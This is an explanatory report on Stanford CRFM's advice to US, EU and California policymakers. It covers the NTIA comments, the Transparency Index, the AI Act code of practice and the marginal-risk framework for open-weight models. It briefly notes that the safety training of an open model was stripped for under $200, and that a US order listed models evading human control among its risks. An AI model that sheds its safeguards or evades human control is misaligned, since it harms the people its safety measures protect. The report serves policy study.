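# Stanford CRFM's policy work in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

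## The Stanford centre and its first advice to government, 2021 to 2023

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University studies how to build and test large AI models and how governments might regulate them. It is part of the interdisciplinary Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which opened in March 2019 and launched the centre in August 2021. According to HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the centre draws its people from more than ten Stanford departments. The computer scientist Percy Liang directs it. Rishi Bommasani, who wrote his doctorate under Liang, became its society lead, responsible for the work on policy and social effects.

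A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, a prominent example in 2023, powered a chatbot, a search engine and a maths tutor. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour; Stanford's papers usually use the term "open foundation model". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before the model exists, though it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

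The term "foundation model" is the centre's own. More than 100 scholars at Stanford coined it in a 2021 paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. By mid-2023 the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act placed duties on "foundation model" providers, and Britain's competition authority had opened a review of the market under that name. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 regulated "dual-use foundation models". In a 2025 Stanford HAI interview, *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, Bommasani counted the term among his most consequential work and called it central to both the EU act and the Biden order. It was central to the order and to the Parliament's draft, but the final EU law uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. A government's use of the term also does not show that it accepted the centre's views on how to regulate these models.

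The centre does much of its policy work with other groups. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), led by the law professor Daniel Ho, works with government agencies on their programmes and supplies legal expertise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, have been regular co-authors. Bommasani is now a senior research scholar and policy fellow at HAI, according to his Stanford HAI profile page, *Rishi Bommasani*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 that they were starting a non-profit research organisation outside the university, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL).

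### How the advice reaches officials

The most visible channel is the reply to a request for comment, a US agency's public call for written advice before it issues a report or makes rules. HAI also publishes policy briefs, short papers that turn academic findings into recommendations, and it released twelve in the academic year 2023–24. Stanford faculty testify as well. Ho, for instance, testified before a House subcommittee in December 2023 and at a California Senate hearing two months later.

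HAI's courses reach people who may never read a brief. Its congressional boot camp, a few days of teaching at Stanford for staff of both parties, first ran on 8–11 August 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) gives an attendance of 26, evidently for that first boot camp, since the report came out before the second. Stanford HAI's syllabus (2023) dates the second to 7–9 August 2023, and the House Committee on Ethics approved a staff member's university-sponsored trip to Stanford that week. Another 26 staffers came in August 2024, bringing the three-year total to more than 75. Liang taught that year's session on the basics of foundation models. The 2025 boot camp had 25 staffers, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

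Online courses reach many more people but presumably affect each of them less. More than 8,000 federal employees registered for a six-session series that HAI ran in October 2023 with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. In August 2024 HAI launched a free course for public servants with the learning platform Apolitical, and 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries had taken it by the time of the 2025 report. HAI also held a one-day boot camp in 2024–25 for 44 staffers from California's executive branch and legislature.

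Two other channels leave less of a public record. HAI holds closed-door workshops where officials, companies and academics can speak candidly; one on open-weight models had 42 participants. Governments also appoint individual researchers. The European Commission made Bommasani an independent chair for work on implementing the AI Act, and the HAI philosopher Rob Reich took leave in April 2024 to advise the new US AI Safety Institute. These routes may well matter more than the written ones, but they are harder to assess because outsiders can't compare a private conversation with the rule that followed it, as they can with a dated public comment.

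These documents are also easy to misattribute, because "CRFM's position" usually means the views of Bommasani, Liang and a group of colleagues that changes from one document to the next. Neither Stanford nor Princeton had adopted the reply that researchers from CRFM, HAI and Princeton sent to the US telecommunications agency in June 2023, and the researchers noted in a footnote that it reflected "the independent views of the undersigned scholars".

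### The June 2023 comment on AI accountability

That agency, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had asked how government and industry could hold AI systems and their makers to account. Stanford HAI's reply, *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), is dated 12 June. Bommasani, Liang and HAI's Daniel Zhang signed it for Stanford, and Kapoor and Narayanan signed for Princeton.

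The signatories saw opacity as the problem. Foundation models were spreading into dozens of market sectors while outsiders knew little about how companies built them or where they were used, and the signatories argued that "we cannot govern what we cannot see." They thought the problem was getting worse and compared it to social media, where in their view governments had waited too long to demand disclosure. As evidence that opacity was increasing, they cited Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue of models and their uses that Bommasani and colleagues had released that March, so at this stage the claim rested on the researchers' own reading of their own catalogue.

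They made three recommendations. The first was that the federal government should monitor the "digital supply chain" of foundation models, by tracking which data and computing power go into which models and which products depend on them. Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo ran on GPT-4, for example, so a fault in OpenAI's model could become a fault in a classroom. The precedent was the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which NTIA itself had helped to develop since 2018. The signatories expected several benefits from such a map:

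- When a model proves faulty, regulators could find the products that contain it, much as the US road safety agency traces a bad batch of brakes to the cars that need recalling.
- It would reveal where many companies lean on one model, so that a single flaw would hit all of them at once.
- It would show which industries use these models, and therefore where the existing regulators' powers run out.

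The second recommendation was public evaluation. The signatories wanted tests with open methods and inspectable results, down to the individual model outputs behind each score. They wanted the tests to cover fairness, robustness and efficiency as well as accuracy, since a more accurate model can also be more discriminatory. They also wanted closed models included, which is the difficult condition because a company can refuse access. The signatories therefore went beyond asking for investment and said government should require every developer to run a programme for outside researchers. To address companies' worries about trade secrets, they suggested contained test environments or letting the developer approve each evaluation. The second option would weaken the requirement considerably, because it gives the company being tested a say over who tests it.

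The worked examples in both cases were Stanford's own: Ecosystem Graphs for monitoring, and HELM, the centre's test suite for language models, for evaluation. There were few alternatives in 2023. But the signatories also asked for more federal money for academic computing and AI research, and they belonged to the group that would benefit.

The third recommendation, research on guardrails for open models, was the most contested. The comment set a stricter standard than "open-weight": the weights had to be available without major restrictions on use, and other researchers had to be able to reproduce the training. Such models, the signatories argued, let outsiders inspect them, let people without a large company's budget build on them, and spread expertise. Their main example of the resulting innovation was Meta's LLaMA, which had led within months to versions small enough for a personal computer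 and to cheaper methods of adapting a model. (LLaMA came with a research-only licence, so it did not meet the comment's own definition.)

Against this stood the argument, which OpenAI's leaders among others had made, that the most advanced models are safer if fewer people can create them. The signatories answered that restriction carries security costs of its own. Outside experts find flaws in open models sooner, and if only a few companies may build capable models, a weakness in one of them spreads through everything built on it. They proposed to divide the burden of safety:

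- Developers of open models would have to publish evaluations before release.
- Companies that build consumer products on those models would answer to the existing regulators for each product.
- Government would strengthen the places where misuse does its damage, for instance by funding cybersecurity and by encouraging social media platforms to resist disinformation.
- Federal funding would pay for research on the remaining risks.

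The division is sensible, since a volunteer developer cannot police what strangers do with a download. But the case for openness relied heavily on precedents such as Linux and Firefox. That analogy is weaker than it looks, because a browser's maintainers can send out a patch, while nobody can withdraw weights that people have already copied. The comment also did not measure how much open models add to the danger, a gap the same researchers tried to fill later that year with the idea of marginal risk.

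### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in October 2023, four months after the comment, gave the centre better evidence for its complaint about opacity. It scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model's abilities and limits, and how they distribute it and monitor its use. The ten companies in the first edition averaged 37 points out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. Stanford HAI called the results "an alarming lack of transparency".

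By the index's second edition, in May 2024, companies were disclosing considerably more, including new information published through the index itself. This is some evidence that public scoring can make companies more open without a law. But in December 2025 Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Alexander Wan and Liang reported in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* that the industry was again withholding key information.

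The index has been the centre's main evidence on company disclosure ever since, and HAI lists policymakers in the United States, Britain, Singapore, the EU and the United Nations among those who have consulted it. A score needs careful reading, though. It records whether a company has told the public something, and a company can be frank about a dangerous model or secretive about a harmless one. (A separate Stanford study, from June 2023, compared developers with the draft EU act.)

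### November 2023: the White House order and the limits of regulation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Researchers from HAI, CRFM and RegLab published a first analysis three days later. On 16 November they published a tracker that broke the order into 150 requirements, so that officials and the public could check whether agencies were carrying them out. The tracker subjected the government to the kind of scrutiny that the index applied to companies and, unlike the June comment, did not argue for a policy. Its practical use ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

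The day before the tracker's release, HAI had published a more sceptical paper, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, by the Stanford researcher Neel Guha and ten co-authors, including Bommasani, Liang and Ho. They examined four schemes that often come up in debates on AI law: making companies disclose information, making them register their models, licensing developers, and auditing their systems. Guha and colleagues asked whether each was technically feasible and whether institutions could run it, and they called the gap between a rule's aim and its likely effect "regulatory misalignment". For example, an audit requirement presupposes an agreed test and enough competent auditors, and a licensing office has to know what makes a model safe enough to license.

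The brief's doubts are in slight tension with the June comment, which two of the same people had signed and which called for compulsory evaluations and access. The two can be reconciled, because if governments lack the information and tests to make strong rules work, they have reason to gather the information and develop the tests first, which is more or less what the comment had recommended. But the brief's doubts also apply to disclosure, the remedy the centre has favoured most consistently.

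### Who pays

In the June 2023 comment, the signatories told NTIA that universities offer "neutral science divorced from commercial interests". HAI's finances are more mixed than that. Stanford HAI reported income of $36.2 million for the 2025 financial year, including $30.3 million in "gifts and other income", $4.6 million from endowments and $1.4 million from sponsored research. The accounts do not list CRFM separately or show how much of the gift money came from companies.

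Stanford HAI receives money from companies. Its *2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists Amazon's cloud business and IBM as founding corporate members. The *HAI Founding Members Program* offers that status for $5 million a year over three years, of which $1.155 million a year goes into a fund that the member can direct to research and other activities at Stanford that match its priorities. Microsoft and Google have given cloud computing credits, and HAI awarded $1.8 million worth to researchers in 2023–24. Some of this support reaches the centre directly. HAI's industry programme lists an extension of HELM to financial tasks, under Liang, among its projects.

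The centre advises governments on how to regulate an industry that helps to pay for its parent institute, which raises a conflict-of-interest concern. The concern has come up around the boot camp, where staff from Google, Meta and Anthropic spoke to congressional aides about industry's role in AI policy. *Stanford University Just Schooled Congress on AI*, Best of AI's summary of press coverage, presents the event as a sign of close ties between academia and industry. It also includes Stanford's response: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy, was the boot camp's main funder, and Russell Wald, then HAI's director of policy, said his division takes no corporate funding. HAI's 2024 report likewise credits philanthropic support for its policy work, naming the foundation and the donors Bob and Dottie King.

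That answer covers HAI's policy staff but not CRFM, which belongs to the institute's research side, which accepts corporate money. The centre's published work still gives some reassurance, since its first Transparency Index ranked Amazon, one of HAI's founding corporate members, last.

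## The EU AI Act and its code of practice, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the term "foundation model" existed. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28 to adopt a draft that added duties for providers of such models, the companies that put them on the market. A day later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten providers against that draft in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* and found that most fell well short.

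The researchers counted 22 duties in Parliament's text and kept the 12 that outsiders could check from public information. These covered training data (three duties), computing power and energy (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each duty, so a perfect score was 48. The two lead authors scored every provider independently. Their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters always agree. All four authors then settled the final scores in discussion.

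BLOOM, an open-weight model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, came first with 36 points and was the only model to reach three quarters of the available points. Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* that ChatGPT ranked in the middle, Anthropic near the bottom with 7 points, and the German company Aleph Alpha last with 5.

Scores were worst on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and testing. Few providers disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data. They reported energy use inconsistently, seldom said whether their safeguards worked, and rarely tested for deliberate misuse. Parliament's draft also required them to explain why they could not reduce the risks that remained, and none of the ten did. Releasing a model openly made some requirements easier to meet and others harder. EleutherAI, which publishes its models, scored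 19 out of 20 on data and computing, while Google's closed PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on deployment, which is easier to monitor when the company controls access.

The law was not yet in force, so no company could have broken it. Companies had no reason to publish records that only a future law would demand, and a low mark could mean either that a company kept no records or that it kept them private. The EU had not yet said how it would interpret the duties. The authors wrote the scales themselves and conceded that their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation".

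They presented the scores as a baseline to show how much would change if companies obeyed the Act, and the objection matters little for that purpose. It matters more for their claim that companies could already comply, which they supported by taking the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each duty, for a total of 42 out of 48. This shows that at least one of the two had met, or nearly met, most of the individual duties. But a single provider with 42 points would need both a closed company's control over deployment and an open project's disclosure about data, and the study's results suggest that few providers have both. They also acknowledged that the 12 duties left out some of the most demanding ones.

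### The deadlock and the two-tier proposal

By late November 2023 the final negotiations between Parliament, the Commission and the Council of member states had stalled over foundation models. Parliament wanted binding duties, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The Commission and Spain, which held the Council's presidency, favoured two tiers, with heavier duties for the most important models. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the cost of compliance, but an alliance of smaller European technology firms wanted duties on model makers.

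On 1 December Stanford CRFM published *Towards compromise*, a proposal by Bommasani, Liang, Ho, the computer scientist Tatsunori Hashimoto and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They objected to leaving all the duties with the companies that build products on a model, because the model's provider often has more power to set the terms of the contract.

The lower tier covered every commercial or well-resourced provider, with exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. Providers would register each model in a public EU database and publish a report on its data sources, training compute, energy use, size, capabilities, risks, test results and permitted uses. Providers of "high-impact" models, the upper tier, would also have to secure the weights against theft, attack their own models to find weaknesses, report the results to the AI Office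 (the Commission's new unit for these rules), and give approved independent auditors access. They would also take part in adverse event reporting, in which providers, users and other third parties report harms or dangerous incidents to a central body once a product is in use.

The proposal's most distinctive element was its trigger for the upper tier, which was a model's demonstrated impact on society. The proposal suggested measuring this by proxies such as the number of paying customers, of applications built on the model, or of people using those applications. It named no threshold, because too little was known about how widely companies used each model, and left the figure to the AI Office. The idea has a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU law that puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. Its weakness is that impact, unlike training compute, shows only once a model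 is in wide use, so a dangerous model with few users would stay in the lower tier.

The authors also roughly estimated the cost of each lower-tier disclosure, since companies had been citing the burden without itemising it. They rated nearly all the items "minimal cost" and three "some cost": the data sources, the data summary, and the account of risks and mitigations. These ratings were judgements without monetary figures, and they left out legal staff. That is a serious omission for data sources, because the authors expected companies to need legal review of disclosures that might expose them to lawsuits. They gave no estimate for the upper tier, and argued only that compliance would cost little compared with building such a model.

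The centre's researchers called the text a potential common ground between the negotiators and "not our view on what constitutes ideal regulation" without the political constraints of the negotiations.

### What the final Act took up

The negotiators reached a deal later in December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. That day Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, which compared Parliament's draft, the Stanford proposal and the final law. They sorted every requirement by whether it called for disclosure or some other action, which providers it covered, and who received the information.

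CRFM researchers counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models. Most are disclosures to governments or to companies that build on the model. Only one is a disclosure to the public, a summary of the training data. The Act has two tiers, as Stanford had proposed, but the upper one is for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Providers of those models must evaluate them, reduce risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act does not guarantee access for independent auditors or set up a system for users and other third parties to report harms.

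The shared two-tier structure is weak evidence of Stanford's influence, because others had proposed it earlier. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) cites press reports that the Commission suggested two tiers orally in negotiations on 2 and 3 October, two months before the Stanford text. Reportedly, all foundation models would face basic duties such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact might also face outside audits. Open Future, an advocacy group, added that its own July paper had recommended something similar. The Stanford authors said they were following Spain on the tiers and had taken the lower tier's disclosures from Parliament's draft with slight changes.

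The proposal's influence would be easier to see where it departed from the negotiators' positions, but the Act mostly did not adopt those parts. The Act's default trigger is compute, although an annex lets the AI Office also consider numbers of business users and registered users. The Act does not include reporting of harms by third parties. Both the Stanford text and the Act did drop the specific reference to copyright from Parliament's version of the training data summary, but negotiators may have had their own reasons, since the Act deals with copyright in a separate duty. Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that they had "extensively engaged" with EU legislators, and outsiders cannot tell what those conversations changed. The public evidence supports the modest claim that the centre gave a worked-out text and some academic backing to a compromise already under discussion.

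### Writing the code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms, and it required the AI Office to have codes of practice spelling them out ready by 2 May 2025. The code is voluntary. Providers that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the code, though this is not conclusive proof, and those that don't sign must show compliance some other way. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they followed the code.

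Independent experts wrote the code of practice, and the AI Office organised the work. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, civil society groups and representatives of member states.

Bommasani served in the working group on transparency and copyright. His Stanford biography calls him a chair, but the title page of the transparency chapter in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists him as vice-chair, beside the co-chair Nuria Oliver. Two other experts, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, led the copyright chapter, and a third chapter covers safety and security. Bommasani's role is the clearest case of direct involvement in the centre's European work, because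 he and Oliver are named on the text that companies now follow. They had limited freedom, however, because they were writing a guide to an Act that had already settled most questions about who receives information.

The transparency chapter contains three measures. First, signatories must document each model and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Second, they must give the relevant parts to the AI Office on request, and to "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on the model. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the signatory normally has 14 days to answer. Third, signatories must keep the records accurate and secure.

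A standard form lists what to document, from the model's architecture to the methods for detecting bias in its data, and marks who may see each item:

| Item on the form | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's size) | At least two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
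| Energy used in training | At least two significant figures | Same | Not included |
| Types of source for the training data | Included | Included | Included |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Included | Included | Not included |
| Acceptable use policy | Included | Included | Included |

Officials must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, may ask only for items they strictly need, and must keep the answers confidential. The code does not require signatories to make the documentation public, but encourages them "to consider" publishing some or all of it. Providers of models under free and open-source licences need not follow these measures unless the model has systemic risk.

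### Criticism from both sides

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code would stifle innovation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Both complaints were about the whole code. The decision by xAI, Elon Musk's company, bears more directly on Bommasani's chapter, because xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

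Civil society groups thought the transparency chapter too weak. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that had commented on three rounds of drafting, wanted providers to be required to publish the documentation so that researchers and journalists could use it. It also criticised the form's open text boxes, because a provider can answer a request for "a general description" of its data with almost nothing. ODI warned that this invites "transparency washing", the appearance of openness without real change. It complained that the last round of consultation had concentrated on the companies the code would govern. ODI welcomed some late improvements, including more detail on how companies obtain and label data, and noted that Hugging Face had published a report in the EU's format soon after the code came out.

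The drafters' published explanations answer these points only in part. When they released the third draft, the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with flexibility as the technology changes, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped measurable performance indicators and tightened the reporting commitments instead. In their introduction to the final chapter, Oliver and Bommasani emphasised confidentiality and ease of use. Flexibility is a fair reason for open text boxes, but it does not explain why the public gets so little information. The more likely reason is that a code meant to help companies comply with the Act could hardly add a duty to publish that the legislators had left out.

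### One disclosure from draft to code

Training compute is one example of how far the audience for disclosures narrowed. Parliament's draft required providers to report the computing power and time used for training in a public EU database. The Stanford proposal kept this information public and made it more exact. Providers would report computing power in FLOPs and hardware in countable units, such as the number of Nvidia A100 chips, and official standards would define how to measure training time. The proposal rated the burden as minimal, since companies probably already track compute to make business decisions.

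The final Act made training compute more important but visible to fewer people. Compute became the default test for systemic risk, and providers must document it for the authorities but do not have to publish it. The code of practice then set how precise the figure must be. The AI Office can ask for a figure such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, while a national authority gets only the power of ten. The code gives a start-up that builds on the model no right to either figure.

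Companies have a commercial reason to keep training compute secret, and OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld GPT-4's in 2023. But the heaviest duties now depend on this figure, and without it the public cannot check whether a provider has put its own model in the right tier. For their August 2024 comparison, the Stanford researchers had to rely on estimates from the research group Epoch, which put eight models above the threshold, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1-405B.

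### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately as a signatory of the safety chapter, and still does not list Meta.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrections. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

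The new arrangements partly provide the two elements that the Stanford researchers had found missing from the Act. Rules that the Commission adopted in July, summarised in Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), set out how it will gain access to models to evaluate them. This access is for the Commission's own evaluations, whereas the Stanford proposal would have made access for independent auditors a standing duty. The Commission also announced channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels collect allegations that a company has broken the rules, which is narrower than a register of harms.

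On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

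Meanwhile, the EU had amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the articles that set the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice legal approval through an implementing act, a binding decision that applies an EU law, and must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The regulation also states that such codes create no presumption of conformity, so a provider cannot rely on its signature as proof that it complies with the Act.

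The AI Act says that the AI Office should have adequate resources, as the Stanford researchers had urged in both of their 2023 papers, but it sets no budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the heaviest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

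## Advice to Washington on open-weight models, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took no position on whether companies should be free to publish the weights of their most powerful models. It told NTIA, the agency that the Stanford researchers had advised on accountability that June, to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and on what government should do about them. The order covered only "dual-use foundation models", defined as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. Its examples were models that help novices build biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control.

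A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them, see how people use them or stop people from altering them. Removing the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost less than $200. Published weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company.

### The December 2023 brief

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had begun work on an answer before the order was issued. They held a public workshop on open models in September 2023, which Klyman (2023) summarised for the centre in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models*. On 13 December ten of them published a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which argued that officials should look at marginal risk, the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond closed models and existing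 technology such as search engines.

They found most of the evidence weak by that test. Studies had shown that language models could supply dangerous biological facts, but the same facts were on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. Disinformation campaigns find it harder to spread falsehoods than to write them. Sexual images were the exception, because open image generators had made it much easier to produce fake nudes of real people and sexual images of children.

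The brief's other main argument was that some rules would burden open developers most without mentioning them. If the law held developers liable for whatever people did with their models, a company that publishes weights could not limit its exposure the way one that controls access could. A watermarking requirement would also disadvantage open developers, because the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text do not survive changes to the model. In a post about the brief, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the researchers warned that such requirements would amount to "a de facto ban". The argument is hard to dispute for watermarks but weaker for liability, because a developer that cannot control misuse after release can still decide whether to release, and liability would make it weigh that decision.

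The researchers also made their case to officials in person. Bommasani told Stanford HAI in 2025 that he had helped arrange a private workshop with the White House and NTIA after the order. NTIA opened its consultation in February 2024 with more than 50 questions. Around then, the Commerce Secretary met a group that included the Stanford centre, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss open models, according to the US Department of Commerce (2024).

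### The marginal risk framework

The paper that grew out of these meetings came out on 27 February 2024, while the consultation was open. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned marginal risk into a procedure with six steps. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and an analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

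1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency behave differently.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences. The analyst can also compare an open release with a restricted one, but must then check whether the restrictions actually work.
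5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of the two cases Kapoor and colleagues examined was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had good tools for this, including free ones such as Metasploit, a kit for testing break-ins. Defenders could use the same tools, and companies paid rewards to people who reported flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. The provider of a closed model can monitor its users, but it would struggle to pick out attackers because security engineers also look for flaws as part of their job. Language models were also helping defenders, for instance by extending the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular bug-finding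 tool. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Their other case was non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), in particular digitally altered sexual pictures of real people. This harm also predates foundation models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let people train an image generator on pictures of a particular person and share it with others, who needed no expertise to use it. Closed image generators can block such requests, but users can easily remove the safeguards from open ones. The software runs on a phone or laptop, so nobody can recall it. Social media platforms can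 take the pictures down, but people can still share them on encrypted or anonymous services. There were already documented victims, and the authors rated the marginal risk considerable.

The finding on non-consensual intimate imagery was based on harm that had already happened. The finding on vulnerability detection is much more likely to go out of date, because it relied on the lack of known cases and a forecast of how defenders would behave.

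Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI itself takes over, calling them speculative.

### Six of seven areas, and the March 2024 comment

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to grade one earlier study for each of seven risks: targeted scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by the Stanford researcher David Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. A month later, the researchers told NTIA that in six of the seven areas, the studies they had analysed gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk.

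That figure reveals little about the size of the danger, because a poor grade points to a gap in the research. NCII is one of the six areas, even though the paper's own assessment found a considerable risk there. A single study also cannot represent all the research on a subject, and the paper notes that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed.

Stanford HAI (2024) published the comment on 27 March. Its 21 signatories, writing in a personal capacity, included Bommasani, Kapoor, Liang, Ho and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. They told NTIA that it did not have enough evidence for a decisive recommendation on the risks, and that "substantive requirements" for developers should wait for substantial evidence. Meanwhile they asked for the following:

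- Federal agencies should assess marginal risk themselves, pay for research on it and consider it when they buy AI systems.
- Government should look for places to intervene after release, such as the platforms that spread abusive images.
- Policymakers should consider making companies disclose more, both to government and to the public.
- New rules should not burden open developers more than rich companies with closed models.

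The signatories devoted more than half of the comment to the benefits of openness. Businesses can adapt an open model to their own data without handing it to another company, and researchers had built a Thai language model this way. Safety researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. The signatories also cited the centre's own Transparency Index, in which open developers had disclosed more than closed ones on nine of 13 dimensions. They repeated their 2023 argument that a wider range of models limits the damage from any single flaw.

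They qualified most of these points themselves. Weights without training data are not enough for some research, including work on bias. Most developers build on the same few open models, which limits variety. Open models also do little to reduce concentration in the market for chips and computing power.

### NTIA's answer

NTIA received 332 comments. Its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. The agency judged the evidence too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It proposed that the government collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits and disclosures, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Possible actions included restricting access to weights.

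The agency assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed models and with other technology, as the Stanford and Princeton researchers had. It added a third comparison, with open weights already in circulation. No rule can recall those weights, so banning the release of a new model helps only if that model is substantially more dangerous than what people can already download.

Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models is sensible for a single decision, but risky when repeated for every release. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them can pass the test while the total danger grows. NTIA partly guarded against this when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

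NTIA also warned that because researchers mostly test models that are already out, the evidence to justify a restriction might arrive only after a dangerous model's release. Its partial solution was to watch the leading closed models, which open models tend to match months or years later, and to measure that delay.

NTIA cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues in at least eight of its notes. It used the paper's framework, its point that hackers may see little reason to replace tools that already work, and its explanation of why open models make the problem of non-consensual intimate imagery worse. It also quoted the paper on a disadvantage of openness, which is that open developers lack the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models. On cyberattacks, however, NTIA did not repeat the paper's low rating. It called the marginal risk unclear and expected it to vary with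 the type of attack and the attacker's skill.

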